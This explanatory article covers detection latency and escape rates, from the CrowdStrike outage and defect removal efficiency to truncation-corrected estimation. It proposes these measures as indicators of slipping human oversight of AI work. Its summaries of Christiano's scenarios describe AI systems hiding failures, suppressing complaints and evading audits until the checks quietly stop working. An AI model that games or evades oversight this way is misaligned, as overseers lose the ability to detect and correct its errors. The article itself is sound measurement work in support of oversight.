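# Error detection latency and escape rates as indicators of slipping evaluation

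## What detection latency and escape rate measure

Detection latency and escape rate measure how well people check work. Detection latency is how long an error stays in a piece of work before someone finds it. Escape rate is the share of errors that get past the check meant to catch them. Software engineers have used escape rates since about 1970 to compare ways of reviewing code, but the same arithmetic applies wherever one party produces something and another checks it, including company accounts, medical diagnoses, scientific papers, and the output of AI systems. For AI output, the two measures might help show whether human checking is keeping up with the work, which is otherwise hard to tell.

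### One error, from entry to repair

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a program called Falcon that runs on its customers' Windows machines and watches for attacks. On 28 February 2024 it released a version with a new detection feature. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, and the code that fed it supplied 20. This was an error in the sense that matters here, a fault that users would want corrected if they knew of it. (Software people say "defect" for the same thing.)

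Several rounds of testing missed the error. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the automated tests used twelve fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning "accept any value", so no test tried to read the missing value. The feature also passed a stress test on 5 March. Four configurations that used it went out to customers between then and 24 April and worked as expected, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

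At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a configuration that did read the 21st field. Machines that loaded it tried to read past the end of the data and crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024) lists Emis Web, which more than half of Britain's GP practices use, among the systems that went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the configuration at 05:27. The same day, its engineers wrote a patch that checks the number of inputs whenever they build the software, and they deployed it on 27 July. The company published its full explanation on 6 August and promised a corrected version of the program by 9 August.

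Detection latency is the time from the error's entry to its detection on 19 July. CrowdStrike does not say when the faulty definition was written, but customers had it by 28 February, so the latency was at least 142 days. Withdrawal took 78 minutes, the first permanent safeguard eight days, and full disclosure 18 days, but these intervals are not part of the latency because they measure how fast the company reacted once it knew.

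People who keep records of errors do not always distinguish these intervals. NDIA (2019), the US defence industry's trade association, separates them in a timeline that marks the latent escape, detection, diagnosis, repair and return to service. But Practical Software and Systems Measurement's *Continuous Iterative Development Measurement Framework* (2021), an industry specification, has a sample table headed "Defect Resolution Lag Time" whose commentary switches between when teams resolved defects and when they detected them. A team that detects every error within an hour but leaves it unfixed for months has a long resolution lag and almost no detection latency.

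The latency also depends on which fault counts as the error. The configuration of 19 July was itself faulty, and a bug in an automated validator had let it through. If the configuration is the error, the latency was at most 78 minutes. Either choice is defensible, but a record that mixes them can't be used to spot a trend.

### Removal efficiency and the counting window

Suppose a team finds 80 errors in a program before release, and 20 more turn up afterwards. Write *B* for the errors found before release and *A* for those found after. Then

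recorded escape rate = *A* / (*B* + *A*) = 20 / 100 = 20%

defect removal efficiency = *B* / (*B* + *A*) = 80 / 100 = 80%

The two always add up to 100%, so anyone who has one has the other.

The idea came to software from hardware. Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, had teams of engineers read through hardware designs that had already passed exhaustive testing, because an error cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts. They found many defects that the tests had missed. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that he moved to software in 1971 and tried the same thing there, partly under pressure to reduce the number of defects that reached customers. The result was the software inspection, in which a team of about four people with fixed roles goes through a design or a piece of code only to look for errors.

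To judge inspections, Fagan defined "error detection efficiency" in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) as the errors an inspection finds divided by the total errors in the product before the inspection. One of his cases was a small program at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, the testing that followed found 8, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The inspections had therefore found 38 of 46 errors, which Fagan gave as 82 percent. His formula calls for every error in the product, but his calculation used only the errors found by the end of those six months, and later users of the measure have had to make the same substitution.

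Capers Jones, who also worked at IBM in the 1970s, later promoted the measure under the name defect removal efficiency. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Jones (2012) traces it to IBM in the early 1970s, where people wanted to compare inspections with testing, but in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (1996) wrote that companies had used it since the 1960s. His definition deserves more trust than his statistics. In DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, the software tester Michael Bolton compared Jones's slides of US averages from 2000 to 2013 and found that none of the figures had changed.

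Jones counts bugs until 90 days after release. A benchmarking group he mentions stops at 30 days, when, by his estimate, customers have reported only about 20% of the bugs they will report in 90. In the example release, 80 errors were found beforehand and 20 later. If half of those 20 turn up within 90 days and all of them within two years, and Jones's 20% ratio holds for the first 30 days, the same program scores as follows:

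| Count stops after | Found after release | Recorded escape rate | Defect removal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| 90 days | 10 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Two years | 20 | 20.0% | 80.0% |

The program and its reviewers are the same in every row. Bolton describes a client whose managers tracked escapes for only six months, although its customers were large corporations that took eighteen months to two years to install an update everywhere. Many bug reports arrived after the managers had stopped counting and the developers had moved to other projects.

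An escape rate can be more misleading still if the time window applies to the numerator but not the denominator. DevelopSense's *DER* reproduces a real company's definition of its escape rate, which Bolton sets as an exercise for testers. The company counted an error as an escape only if it was reported within a year of release, but the total included errors reported at any time. A bug reported in month 18 therefore increased the denominator but not the numerator, so late discoveries improved the score.

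A longer window gives a more accurate figure, but the figure arrives later. *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, notes that a figure computed later is more meaningful but less useful to the current project.

### Stage, severity and finder

A single rate for a whole release combines the results of several checks. To separate them, engineers tabulate where each error entered against where someone found it. The table below, condensed from one in the RIT slides, merges three kinds of testing and uses numbers invented for teaching.

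| Found during | Entered in requirements | Entered in design | Entered in coding | Entered in testing or later | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5 | | | | 5 |
| Design | 2 | 14 | | | 16 |
| Coding | 3 | 9 | 49 | | 61 |
| Testing | 1 | 8 | 43 | 14 | 66 |
| Use after release | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| **Total entered** | 15 | 38 | 98 | 15 | 166 |

By the end of the design stage, for example, 15 requirements errors and 38 design errors had entered the work. Reviewers had already removed 5 of them during the requirements stage, which left 48 to find. The design reviewers found 16, so the removal efficiency of that stage was 16/48, or 33%. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) defines "defect detection percentage" similarly, as the number of defects found by one level of testing divided by that number plus the number found afterwards by any means.

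The figure for the whole process is 148/166, or 89%, because the coders and testers caught many of the errors that the design reviewers missed. The overall rate can therefore stay the same when one check gets much worse, as long as a later check catches the errors it misses. If the design reviewers had missed the 16 errors they found and the testers had caught them instead, the overall figure would still be 89%.

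The table also gives a rough measure of latency, in stages instead of days. This measure depends on the record giving the true point of entry. Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, cites the Y2K problem, which ended up in program code but began as a corporate requirement to save storage space. Dating it from the code would understate its latency.

Careful users split the counts by severity because trivial faults can distort the escape rate. In the 80-and-20 example, if reviewers log another 100 trivial faults before release, the rate falls from 20% to 10%, even though they have caught no more of the errors that matter. RIT recommends leaving out minor and cosmetic defects altogether because nitpicking moves the figure so easily. The overall rate can also hide a high escape rate for serious errors. If 10 of the 80 early errors and 10 of the 20 late ones were serious, the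 escape rate is 20% for all errors but 50% for serious ones. Fagan's inspectors already recorded each error as major or minor.

The counts are also split by who found the error. In Practical Software and Systems Measurement's example of a first release, the developers caught 48 of 60 known defects, an internal customer such as a separate test team found 9, and outside customers found 3. The total escape ratio is 20%, but only 5% of the defects reached outside customers. An error that the test team finds requires some rework, while one that an outside customer finds has passed every check the organisation has and may already have done harm. The outside discovery share is the share of discovered errors that outsiders find first, here 3 in 60. It also depends on the outsiders, so a product with few users, or users who don't complain, will have a low share.

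Even with these splits, someone has to decide what to count. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, lists some complications: repairs that introduce new errors, errors inherited from an earlier release, errors that the company's own staff find after release, and reports that turn out not to describe an error. There is no uniquely right way to treat these, but measuring a trend requires treating them the same way throughout.

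### Errors that nobody finds

All the rates so far are *recorded* rates, built from errors that somebody found. The *true* escape rate is the share of all errors entering a check that get past it, whether or not anyone ever notices them. If *U* is the number still undiscovered, then

true escape rate = (*A* + *U*) / (*B* + *A* + *U*)

In the earlier example, 80 errors were found before release and 20 after. If the program contains another 60 that nobody knows about, the recorded escape rate is still 20%, but the true rate is 80 out of 160, or 50%.

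The 60 hidden errors are missing from the latency figures as well, because latency can be calculated only once an error is discovered. So a program whose users notice few of its errors can have both a low recorded escape rate and a short average latency. The CrowdStrike mismatch was missing from both measures until 19 July. If the company had never shipped a configuration that used the 21st field, the error might still be undiscovered.

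If an auditor then reviews the program after five years and finds 20 of the 60 undetected errors, the recorded escape rate jumps to 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the average latency jumps too. The true escape rate is still 50%. Someone who watched only the recorded figures would conclude either that the original review was worse than it had seemed, which is correct, or that reviewing had recently deteriorated, which is wrong because the figures rose as a result of the audit.

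Fagan suggested a rough way to estimate how many errors remain after an inspection. If inspections reliably catch half of the errors and one has just found 10, there are probably about 10 left. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing the catch rate, and a rate taken from earlier records leaves out the errors that nobody found in those earlier products.

Evaluation is slipping when checks catch a falling share of the errors put before them, or catch them later than they used to. This is easy to confuse with a rise in the number of errors. Suppose reviewers catch 80 out of 100 errors in one year and 160 out of 200 in the next. Escapes double from 20 to 40, but evaluation has not slipped, because the reviewers still catch 80% of errors. If they catch only 140 of the 200, evaluation has slipped, and the true escape rate has risen from 20% to 30%. Evaluation has also slipped if they still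 catch 160 but typically take two months instead of a week. To see either change in real records, one has to group errors by the period in which they entered the work (an entry cohort) and follow each cohort for the same length of time.

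## The argument that slower discovery signals failing evaluation

The worry that evaluation is slipping comes largely from scenarios in which AI does more and more of the world's work, and the work looks good on every measure people can check while faults they can't check build up. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one such scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising someone's wealth on paper is easier than giving them real control over resources. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well, so Christiano expects it to favour the measurable goals even more than institutions already do. A police force run this way would reduce the number of complaints, eventually by hiding its failures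 and suppressing complaints.

For a while, people notice such problems and fix them by choosing better measures. Christiano expects this job to become too complex for human reasoning, and he thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to economies, cultures and states. It predicts that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and that companies that insist on strict oversight will lose out to companies that don't. When people do review the decisions of an AI-run bureaucracy, they may depend on yet more AI to do so. In this scenario, GDP grows and public services run efficiently while human oversight weakens.

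*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But people could lose track of errors in delegated work even if the larger scenario never came true.

One can infer from the scenarios in Christiano and in Kulveit and colleagues that if people are falling behind, errors in AI-produced work should take longer to find, and outsiders should be the first to notice a growing share of them. Neither source proposes measuring detection latency. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They add that it is hard to measure how well a society serves human interests because there is often no external reference point. Errors provide a modest one, because some are hard to dispute once found, such as a program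 reading a field that doesn't exist.

### A proposal to record it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, make the most direct proposal for collecting such data. They list 14 metrics for companies that use AI to carry out AI research and development. The ninth, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", deals with defects. A company would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as proposed code changes, analyses of experiments, and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item it would record:

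- whether a person reviewed it, and what kind of review it was
- how much AI systems helped with the review
- what defects it had, and how severe they were
- whether the defects came to light during review, between review and production, or in production

The company would then report the proportion of items with defects and the time until discovery, broken down by severity.

The indicators are meant to track the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing outputs for errors. The gap can widen if AI systems produce more work or make more errors, if a company employs fewer researchers who could check the work, or if it has enough reviewers but decides not to use them. AI could also narrow the gap by making fewer errors than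 people do, helping with reviews, and leaving detailed logs.

Chan and colleagues treat a rise in the frequency of defects as a sign that the gap is growing. But these are recorded defects, so a company may report fewer when its reviewers become careless. The time until discovery could reveal the carelessness, but Chan and colleagues don't explain how to interpret a change in it.

The paper acknowledges that, of the metrics it recommends to companies for tracking oversight, this one takes the most effort. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and "human review" may mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. Companies would also need to label which parts of work done by both humans and AI came from the AI. Existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make the AI's record look too good.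 Outsiders would struggle to verify the figures, and companies might not want to publish evidence of poor oversight.

### A model with two rates of discovery

A simple model shows what a change in latency could mean. Suppose that an undiscovered error has the same chance of discovery every day, however long it has been there. Insiders, meaning the organisation's own reviewers and testers, find it at rate *a* per day, and outsiders find it at rate *b*. The average wait is one divided by the total rate, just as a one-in-six chance of throwing a six means an average wait of six throws:

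mean latency = 1 / (*a* + *b*)

outside discovery share = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If insiders find 9% of the remaining errors each day and outsiders find 1%, the mean latency is 10 days and outsiders find 10% of the errors. The table shows what happens when either group speeds up or slows down.

| Change | *a* | *b* | Mean latency | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 days | 10% |
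| Insiders half as fast | 0.045 | 0.01 | 18 days | 18% |
| Both half as fast | 0.045 | 0.005 | 20 days | 10% |
| Outsiders twice as fast | 0.09 | 0.02 | 9 days | 18% |
| Outsiders half as fast | 0.09 | 0.005 | 10.5 days | 5% |

The outside share alone is a poor indicator. It reaches 18% when insiders slow down, but also when insiders work as before and outsiders look harder. If both groups find errors half as fast, the share doesn't change, even though errors last twice as long. This could happen if insiders and outsiders came to rely on the same AI tools for checking, because both would miss whatever the tools miss. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason.

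Latency can also fail to reveal a loss of independent scrutiny. When outsiders alone become half as fast at finding errors, the organisation loses half of its independent scrutiny, but latency rises by only half a day. The outside share falls to 5%, which looks like an improvement. Medicine lost much of its independent scrutiny when hospitals stopped performing most autopsies.

The two measures are more informative together. If the mean latency is *T* and the outside share is *s*, then *a* = (1 − *s*) / *T* and *b* = *s* / *T*. In the second row, 82% divided by 18.2 days gives 0.045, so the calculation correctly shows that it was the insiders who slowed down.

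The model leaves out several complications: outsiders usually can't start looking for errors until release, some errors are much harder to find than others, and some are never found.

### How the undiscovered stock grows

Latency also helps determine how many undiscovered errors are in the work at any moment. The relevant result comes from the study of queues. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, looks back on the theorem *L* = λ*W*, which he proved in 1961. It states that the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. The items don't have to leave in the order in which they came. An exposition of the theorem, *Little's Law*, uses the example of a wine cellar whose owner may pick any bottle. Errors work the same way:

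undiscovered stock = errors entering per day × mean latency

If 5 errors a day enter the work and the mean latency is 10 days, there are 50 undiscovered errors on average. Suppose AI triples the output at the same error rate, and the mean latency doubles because nobody hired more reviewers. Then 15 errors enter each day and take 20 days to find, so the average number of undiscovered errors rises sixfold to 300.

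The law describes averages over a steady period, and the stock needs time to build up. In the two-rate model it reaches about 290 errors after two months. At first, a count of errors found is misleading because it falls while three times as many errors are entering the work. On the first day there are still only about 50 errors to find, and people now find them half as fast, so discoveries drop from 5 a day to 2.5. They take more than four days to return to 5. If the latencies were 10 and 20 months instead of days, the dip would last more than four months.

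Once the stock of undiscovered errors is steady, discoveries match arrivals at 15 a day, whatever the latency, as long as people eventually find every error. A steady monthly count of bugs found can therefore mean a small stock that people find quickly or a large one that they find slowly, and only the latency distinguishes the two. The latency in the formula has to be the average for all errors, including those still undiscovered. Using the average for only the errors already found usually underestimates the stock.

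### Why more reliable AI may get less checking

Discovery slowed in the example because reviewers had too much work, but it may also slow because checking no longer seems worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI system is nearly always right, a reviewer spends most of the day confirming correct work, and keeping that reviewer alert costs more and more. Some organisations may then rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the better system, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

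*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general version of the argument. In its model, an AI sometimes makes errors, and a worker chooses how much effort to spend checking for them. More effort makes the worker more likely to catch an error. The employer can see only whether the final answer is correct, not how much effort the worker made, so extra care benefits the worker only in the rare cases where the AI was wrong.

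In a simple case, effort *e* catches a share *e* of the AI's errors and costs the worker *e*²/2. If the employer pays *R* for each correct answer and the AI's error rate is *p*, extra effort earns the worker *R* × *p* per unit and costs *e* per unit, so the worker stops at *e* = *R* × *p*. To get half of the errors caught, the employer has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*, which is 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 at 1%, and 500 at 0.1%. The effort costs the worker 0.125 in each case.

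Random spot checks don't solve the problem when pay depends only on whether answers are correct. Yin and colleagues prove that, under any such scheme, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It grows at least as fast as 1/*p* under simple schemes. For more complex ones, their proof guarantees only that it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p* if workers are indifferent to risk.

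The proposed solution is to make the AI give a wrong answer on purpose in a small fraction of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct it. The incentive to check then depends on how often the employer plants errors instead of how often the AI makes them. In the simple case, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 for each correction is enough for workers to catch half of them, at an average cost of 0.25 per task. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from natural ones.

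These models assume that workers care only about pay and effort, so they are no evidence for the claim in Wharton's summary that professional norms alone can't sustain attention. The more basic claim, that people relax when AI seems reliable, has some experimental support. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. It recommends letting the AI decide those cases alone and giving people the uncertain ones.

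Less checking doesn't necessarily mean more undiscovered errors. In the earlier example, 5 errors a day enter the work, with *a* = 0.09 and *b* = 0.01. If the AI becomes ten times as reliable while pay stays the same, effort falls to a tenth. If the insiders' detection rate falls with it, to 0.009, the mean latency rises from 10 days to 53 and the outside share rises from 10% to 53%. Both changes reflect a real decline in checking, but only 0.5 errors a day now enter the work, so the stock of undiscovered errors falls from 50 to 26. The tenfold improvement in the AI only roughly halves the stock, and that gain disappears if the organisation gives the AI twice as much work.

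### Objections to latency as a warning sign

Average latency can rise because people have become better at finding errors, as in the earlier example of the five-year audit. This is a realistic worry, since AI tools uncovered many decade-old software flaws in 2026. If a team finds 150 errors in a month with an average latency of 10 days, and a new tool finds 10 more that are ten years old, the average rises to about 240 days. Grouping errors by entry cohort removes this distortion, and the month's median would hardly change even without grouping.

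A change in the mix of errors is harder to deal with. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy to find and last an average of 2 days, while the other 10% are hard and last 82 days. The overall average is 10 days. If better AI eliminates all the easy errors, the average rises to 82 days, even though people find each kind as fast as before. With 5 new errors a day at the start, the stock of undetected errors falls from 50 to 41. So analysts should compare latencies for errors of the same kind and severity, and estimate the stock as well as the average. The objection is limited, though, because people may find AI-introduced errors harder to notice, as Chan and colleagues point out. If AI adds new hard errors as well as removing easy ones, the work needs more oversight than it used to, and the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight provided widens even if reviewers are as good as ever.

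Latency is also slow to measure, since a delay of three years takes three years to observe. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, and that by the time they show a problem there may be much less opportunity to intervene. Catalini and colleagues suggest why this matters most where checking is already weak. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. That time is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. They count the whole period in which an error remains undetected as part of the cost, because the verifier is responsible for the outcome throughout. If they are right, firms will be most tempted to skip checks on work with slow feedback, where latency data also arrive last.

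Analysts can shorten the wait by measuring the share of errors in each cohort that people find within a fixed period. If the mean latency in the two-rate model rises from 10 days to 20, the share found within 10 days falls from 63% to 39%, and analysts can see the drop after 10 days. When errors take years to surface, people would find too few of them in a short period for this measure to help much.

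The most serious objection concerns errors that nobody ever finds. Suppose that one in twenty of the 5 daily errors can't be detected by insiders or outsiders. After a year, about 90 of these have accumulated, more than the detectable errors waiting to be found, but the recorded latency is still 10 days.

Christiano's later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), shows how AI could make this worse. People in the story can no longer understand the work, so they judge it by results. Whenever they discover a fraud or correct an audit, they penalise the AI systems responsible. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will later recognise as fraud, which helps at first. People add more sensors and audit the auditors, but AI systems come to build and run these checks too. Eventually the checks stop working, and no report shows it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we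 efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the same concern more briefly, warning that repeatedly strengthening the measurements could produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. Latency and outside share would both look excellent until the failure.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a further problem that would not appear in an error log. In their scenario, society can drift away from human interests while each AI system does exactly what its users asked, so there may be no individual error to record.

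Despite these objections, a rise in latency is still informative. If reviewers take longer to find ordinary, familiar errors, they are probably not doing better with subtle ones. But a fall in latency is only weak evidence that evaluation is working well. Even real progress may have a drawback. Christiano noted in 2019 that people who become good at stopping small failures may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. To learn about errors that don't surface by themselves, someone has to plant known errors or have independent experts re-examine a random sample of old work.

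### Reading the two measures together

Each combination of changes has at least one harmless and one worrying explanation. The table gives a plausible example of each and a fact that would help tell them apart.

| Latency | Outside share | Benign reading | Worrying reading | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | AI has eliminated the easy errors that insiders used to catch quickly | Insiders are checking less, or can't keep up | Latency in recent entry cohorts for errors of the same kind and severity |
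| Up | Unchanged | Insiders and outsiders have both acquired tools that find old errors | Both now rely on the same AI tools and miss the same errors | Latency in recent cohorts, and a check of a random sample without those tools |
| Up | Down | Insiders have started to search old work | Outsiders have lost access or stopped looking | How old the errors found by insiders are, and how many outsiders still examine the work |
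| Down | Up | More users or independent experts are looking | The organisation releases work with less checking, and customers quickly run into the errors | Whether the insiders' rate, (1 − *s*) / *T*, has held steady |
| Down | Down | Insiders catch more errors, and catch them sooner | The hard errors have stopped surfacing at all | The miss rate on planted errors, or an independent audit of a random sample of old work |

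## Estimating latency when many errors have not been found

A decline in checking affects recent work first, but latency is hardest to measure in recent work. Many of the errors there have not been found yet, and those that have are mostly ones that surfaced quickly. Statisticians call the resulting bias right truncation. Most of the remedies come from epidemiologists, who encounter it when estimating how long a disease takes to develop, and from insurers, who encounter it when estimating how many accidents their customers have yet to report.

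### Why recent errors look short-lived

Suppose an analyst lists every error discovered by 31 December. An error that entered the work on 1 July is on the list if someone found it within 183 days, but one that entered on 1 December is there only if someone found it within 30. The list therefore includes July errors that took 60 days to find but omits December errors that will take just as long. As a result, a simple average of the latencies on the list is too low.

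The table shows how large the effect is when each undiscovered error has a 1% chance of being found each day, so the true mean latency is 100 days.

| Days since the errors entered | Share found so far | Mean latency of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98% | 93 days |
| 200 | 86% | 69 days |
| 100 | 63% | 42 days |
| 50 | 39% | 23 days |

The newer errors have had less time to surface. That is why people seem to become four times as fast at finding errors as the last column goes from the oldest errors to the newest.

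The bias can be large in real data. In *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) studied 304 people in the UK who died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. They died an average of 7.1 days after their first symptoms. But most of them fell ill in the second half of March, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in the sample only by dying within about five days. When Seaman and colleagues allowed for this, they used one standard model to estimate a mean of between 19 and 36 days, depending on how they fitted it.

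Right truncation is easy to confuse with right censoring, which is less of a problem. If someone has reported a bug but nobody has fixed it, its repair time is censored. The analyst knows that the bug exists and that it has waited at least, say, 40 days, and standard statistical methods can use that partial information. An undiscovered error leaves no trace in the record, so the analyst doesn't even know how many are missing. (Planted errors avoid the problem, since whoever planted them has a complete list.)

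### Growth makes discovery look faster

An analyst can group errors by when they entered the work or by when someone discovered them. Grouping by discovery date makes the average latency depend on how fast the amount of work is growing, even though it seems to avoid truncation because every error discovered in March, for example, already has a known latency. When output is growing, most of the errors available to discover are recent, so discoveries have short latencies. Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*, compare this to a growing population, which has more young people than its death rates alone would suggest.

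Suppose that the true latency is exponential with a mean of 100 days, as in the table, and that output doubles every 100 days with a constant error rate. The growth rate is then ln 2 / 100, or about 0.0069 per day. Among the errors discovered today, the number with latency *t* is proportional to two things:

- the number that entered *t* days ago, which is proportional to *e*^(−0.0069*t*)
- the chance that an error surfaces after *t* days, which is proportional to *e*^(−0.01*t*)

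Multiplying the two exponentials gives another, *e*^(−0.0169*t*), with a mean of 1/(0.01 + 0.0069), or about 59 days. The errors found so far were therefore about 59 days old on average when they were found, although the average error lasts 100 days.

The next table gives the same average for other situations. The first three rows show where the figure settles if conditions persist.

| Situation | True mean latency | Mean among errors discovered on a given day |
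|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every 100 days | 100 days | 59 days |
| Same growth, errors found half as fast | 200 days | 84 days |
| Output doubles every 58 days, errors found half as fast | 200 days | 59 days |
| Growth stopped 100 days ago, checking unchanged | 100 days | 72 days |
| Growth stopped 200 days ago, checking unchanged | 100 days | 85 days |
| Growth stopped long ago, checking unchanged | 100 days | 100 days |

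When the true latency doubles, the observed average rises by only 42%, and if growth speeds up at the same time, it may not rise at all. This is a realistic danger with AI, which could both accelerate output and overload reviewers. The average can also rise when review hasn't changed. Two hundred days after growth stops, it has reached 85 days, and nobody could tell from that figure alone whether growth had stopped or checking had seriously declined.

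If growth is steady and the analyst knows its rate, they can reverse the calculation. Subtracting 0.0069 from 1/59 gives 0.01 per day, or a mean of 100 days. However, growth is rarely that steady. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends grouping by the first event, here by entry cohort, and then correcting for truncation. It warns against correcting for growth as well, because the truncation and growth biases are equivalent under exponential growth and a second correction overshoots. In the example, the second correction would subtract another 0.0069 and give a mean latency of more than 320 days.

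### Following each cohort for the same time

The simplest remedy is to compare cohorts over the same length of time after entry. An analyst might count only the errors found within 200 days of entry and leave out cohorts younger than 200 days. This requires no assumption about growth or the shape of the latency distribution.

Nobody knows how many errors a real cohort contains, so the analyst can't calculate the share found within a fixed period and has to compare two counts, such as the errors found within 100 days and those found within 200. If the mean latency is 100 days, people find 73% of the 200-day total in the first 100 days. If the mean rises to 200 days, they find 62%. The share of all errors found in the first 100 days would fall more than twice as far, so the change is harder to detect from discovered errors and takes more data. With 100 discovered errors in each of two cohorts,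 chance would produce a gap of at least 11 points about one time in ten.

The analyst also needs reliable entry dates, but often the record shows only that an error entered between two releases. Charniga and colleagues recommend methods that treat the date as a range, because assuming the midpoint can bias the estimate. According to Park and colleagues, the remaining bias is small when the range is short compared with the delays. A three-month range still matters a lot for an error that lasts only a few weeks.

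Finally, the cohorts have to be under similar scrutiny. If a new tool searches all existing code in June, a cohort that is 50 days old then will look different from one that is 250 days old, even if reviewers were equally careful with both.

### Estimating what recent cohorts are missing

Waiting 200 days may be too slow, and methods that correct for truncation use the younger cohorts as well. They compare each latency with the latencies that the analyst could have observed. epinowcast's *Guide to the statistical models implemented in epidist*, which documents a current software package, gives the formula. If *f*(*t*) is the probability density of a latency *t*, and *F*(*a*) is the probability that someone finds an error within *a* days, then an error that entered *a* days before the cutoff contributes

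*f*(*t*) / *F*(*a*)

If an error entered 50 days ago and someone found it 20 days later, the formula divides by the probability that an error surfaces within 50 days. That probability is 0.39 if the mean latency is 100 days and 0.22 if it is 200 days. The analyst tries different means and keeps the one that makes the whole list of discoveries most probable.

Much of this work dates from the AIDS epidemic. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, dealt with patients whom researchers learned of only at the second of two events. For instance, someone infected through a blood transfusion might enter the data at diagnosis, and researchers would then trace the date of infection. Patients with long incubation times were missing because they weren't yet ill. Charniga and colleagues cite an early 2020 estimate of the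 COVID-19 incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days when corrected for such missing cases. With the correction, the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases rose from 10 days to 14.

Insurers have to set money aside for claims "incurred but not reported", meaning accidents that have happened but that they haven't yet heard about. They usually estimate these claims with the chain ladder, a method that needs only arithmetic. The table below applies it to errors, with invented numbers, as of the end of 2025. Each row is an entry cohort, the figures are cumulative, and those in italics are estimates.

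| Year of entry | Found by end of that year | Found one year later | Found two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2024 | 120 | 180 | *198* |
| 2025 | 160 | *240* | *264* |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Compare the first two columns for the cohorts that have both figures. The total rose from 100 + 120 = 220 to 150 + 180 = 330, a factor of 1.5.
2. Do the same for the second and third columns. Only the 2023 cohort has both, and it rose from 150 to 165, a factor of 1.1.
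3. Apply the factors to the incomplete rows. The 2024 cohort should reach 180 × 1.1 = 198, and the 2025 cohort should reach 160 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 264.

An estimated 18 errors from 2024 and 104 from 2025 have yet to be found within this period. The factors also describe latency, because each one is the share of claims reported by one date divided by the share reported by an earlier date (*Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting*, 2023). Multiplying 1.5 by 1.1 gives 1.65, so of the errors that people find by the end of the second year after entry, they find 1/1.65, or 61%, in the year of entry.

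The chain ladder corrects for truncation. *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data* (2019) points out that insurers track only the claims they have made a payment on, not every policy that might produce a claim. Similarly, a software company tracks the errors people have reported, not every line of code that might contain one.

These estimates normally assume that latency hasn't changed. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, which deals with European HIV records, notes that delays can't be estimated without some assumption about how they change over time. The usual assumption is that they are stable.

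This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a decline in checking, because the method assumes there has been none. Suppose the 2025 cohort contains 320 errors that will surface by the end of 2027, but reviewers have slowed down and found only half of them in the first year instead of 61%. They have still found 160, so the table is the same and the chain ladder still predicts 264, which makes slower checking look like fewer errors. Delays do change in practice. Park and colleagues found that reporting delays in the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone varied over time by far more than any bias from truncation or imprecise dates.

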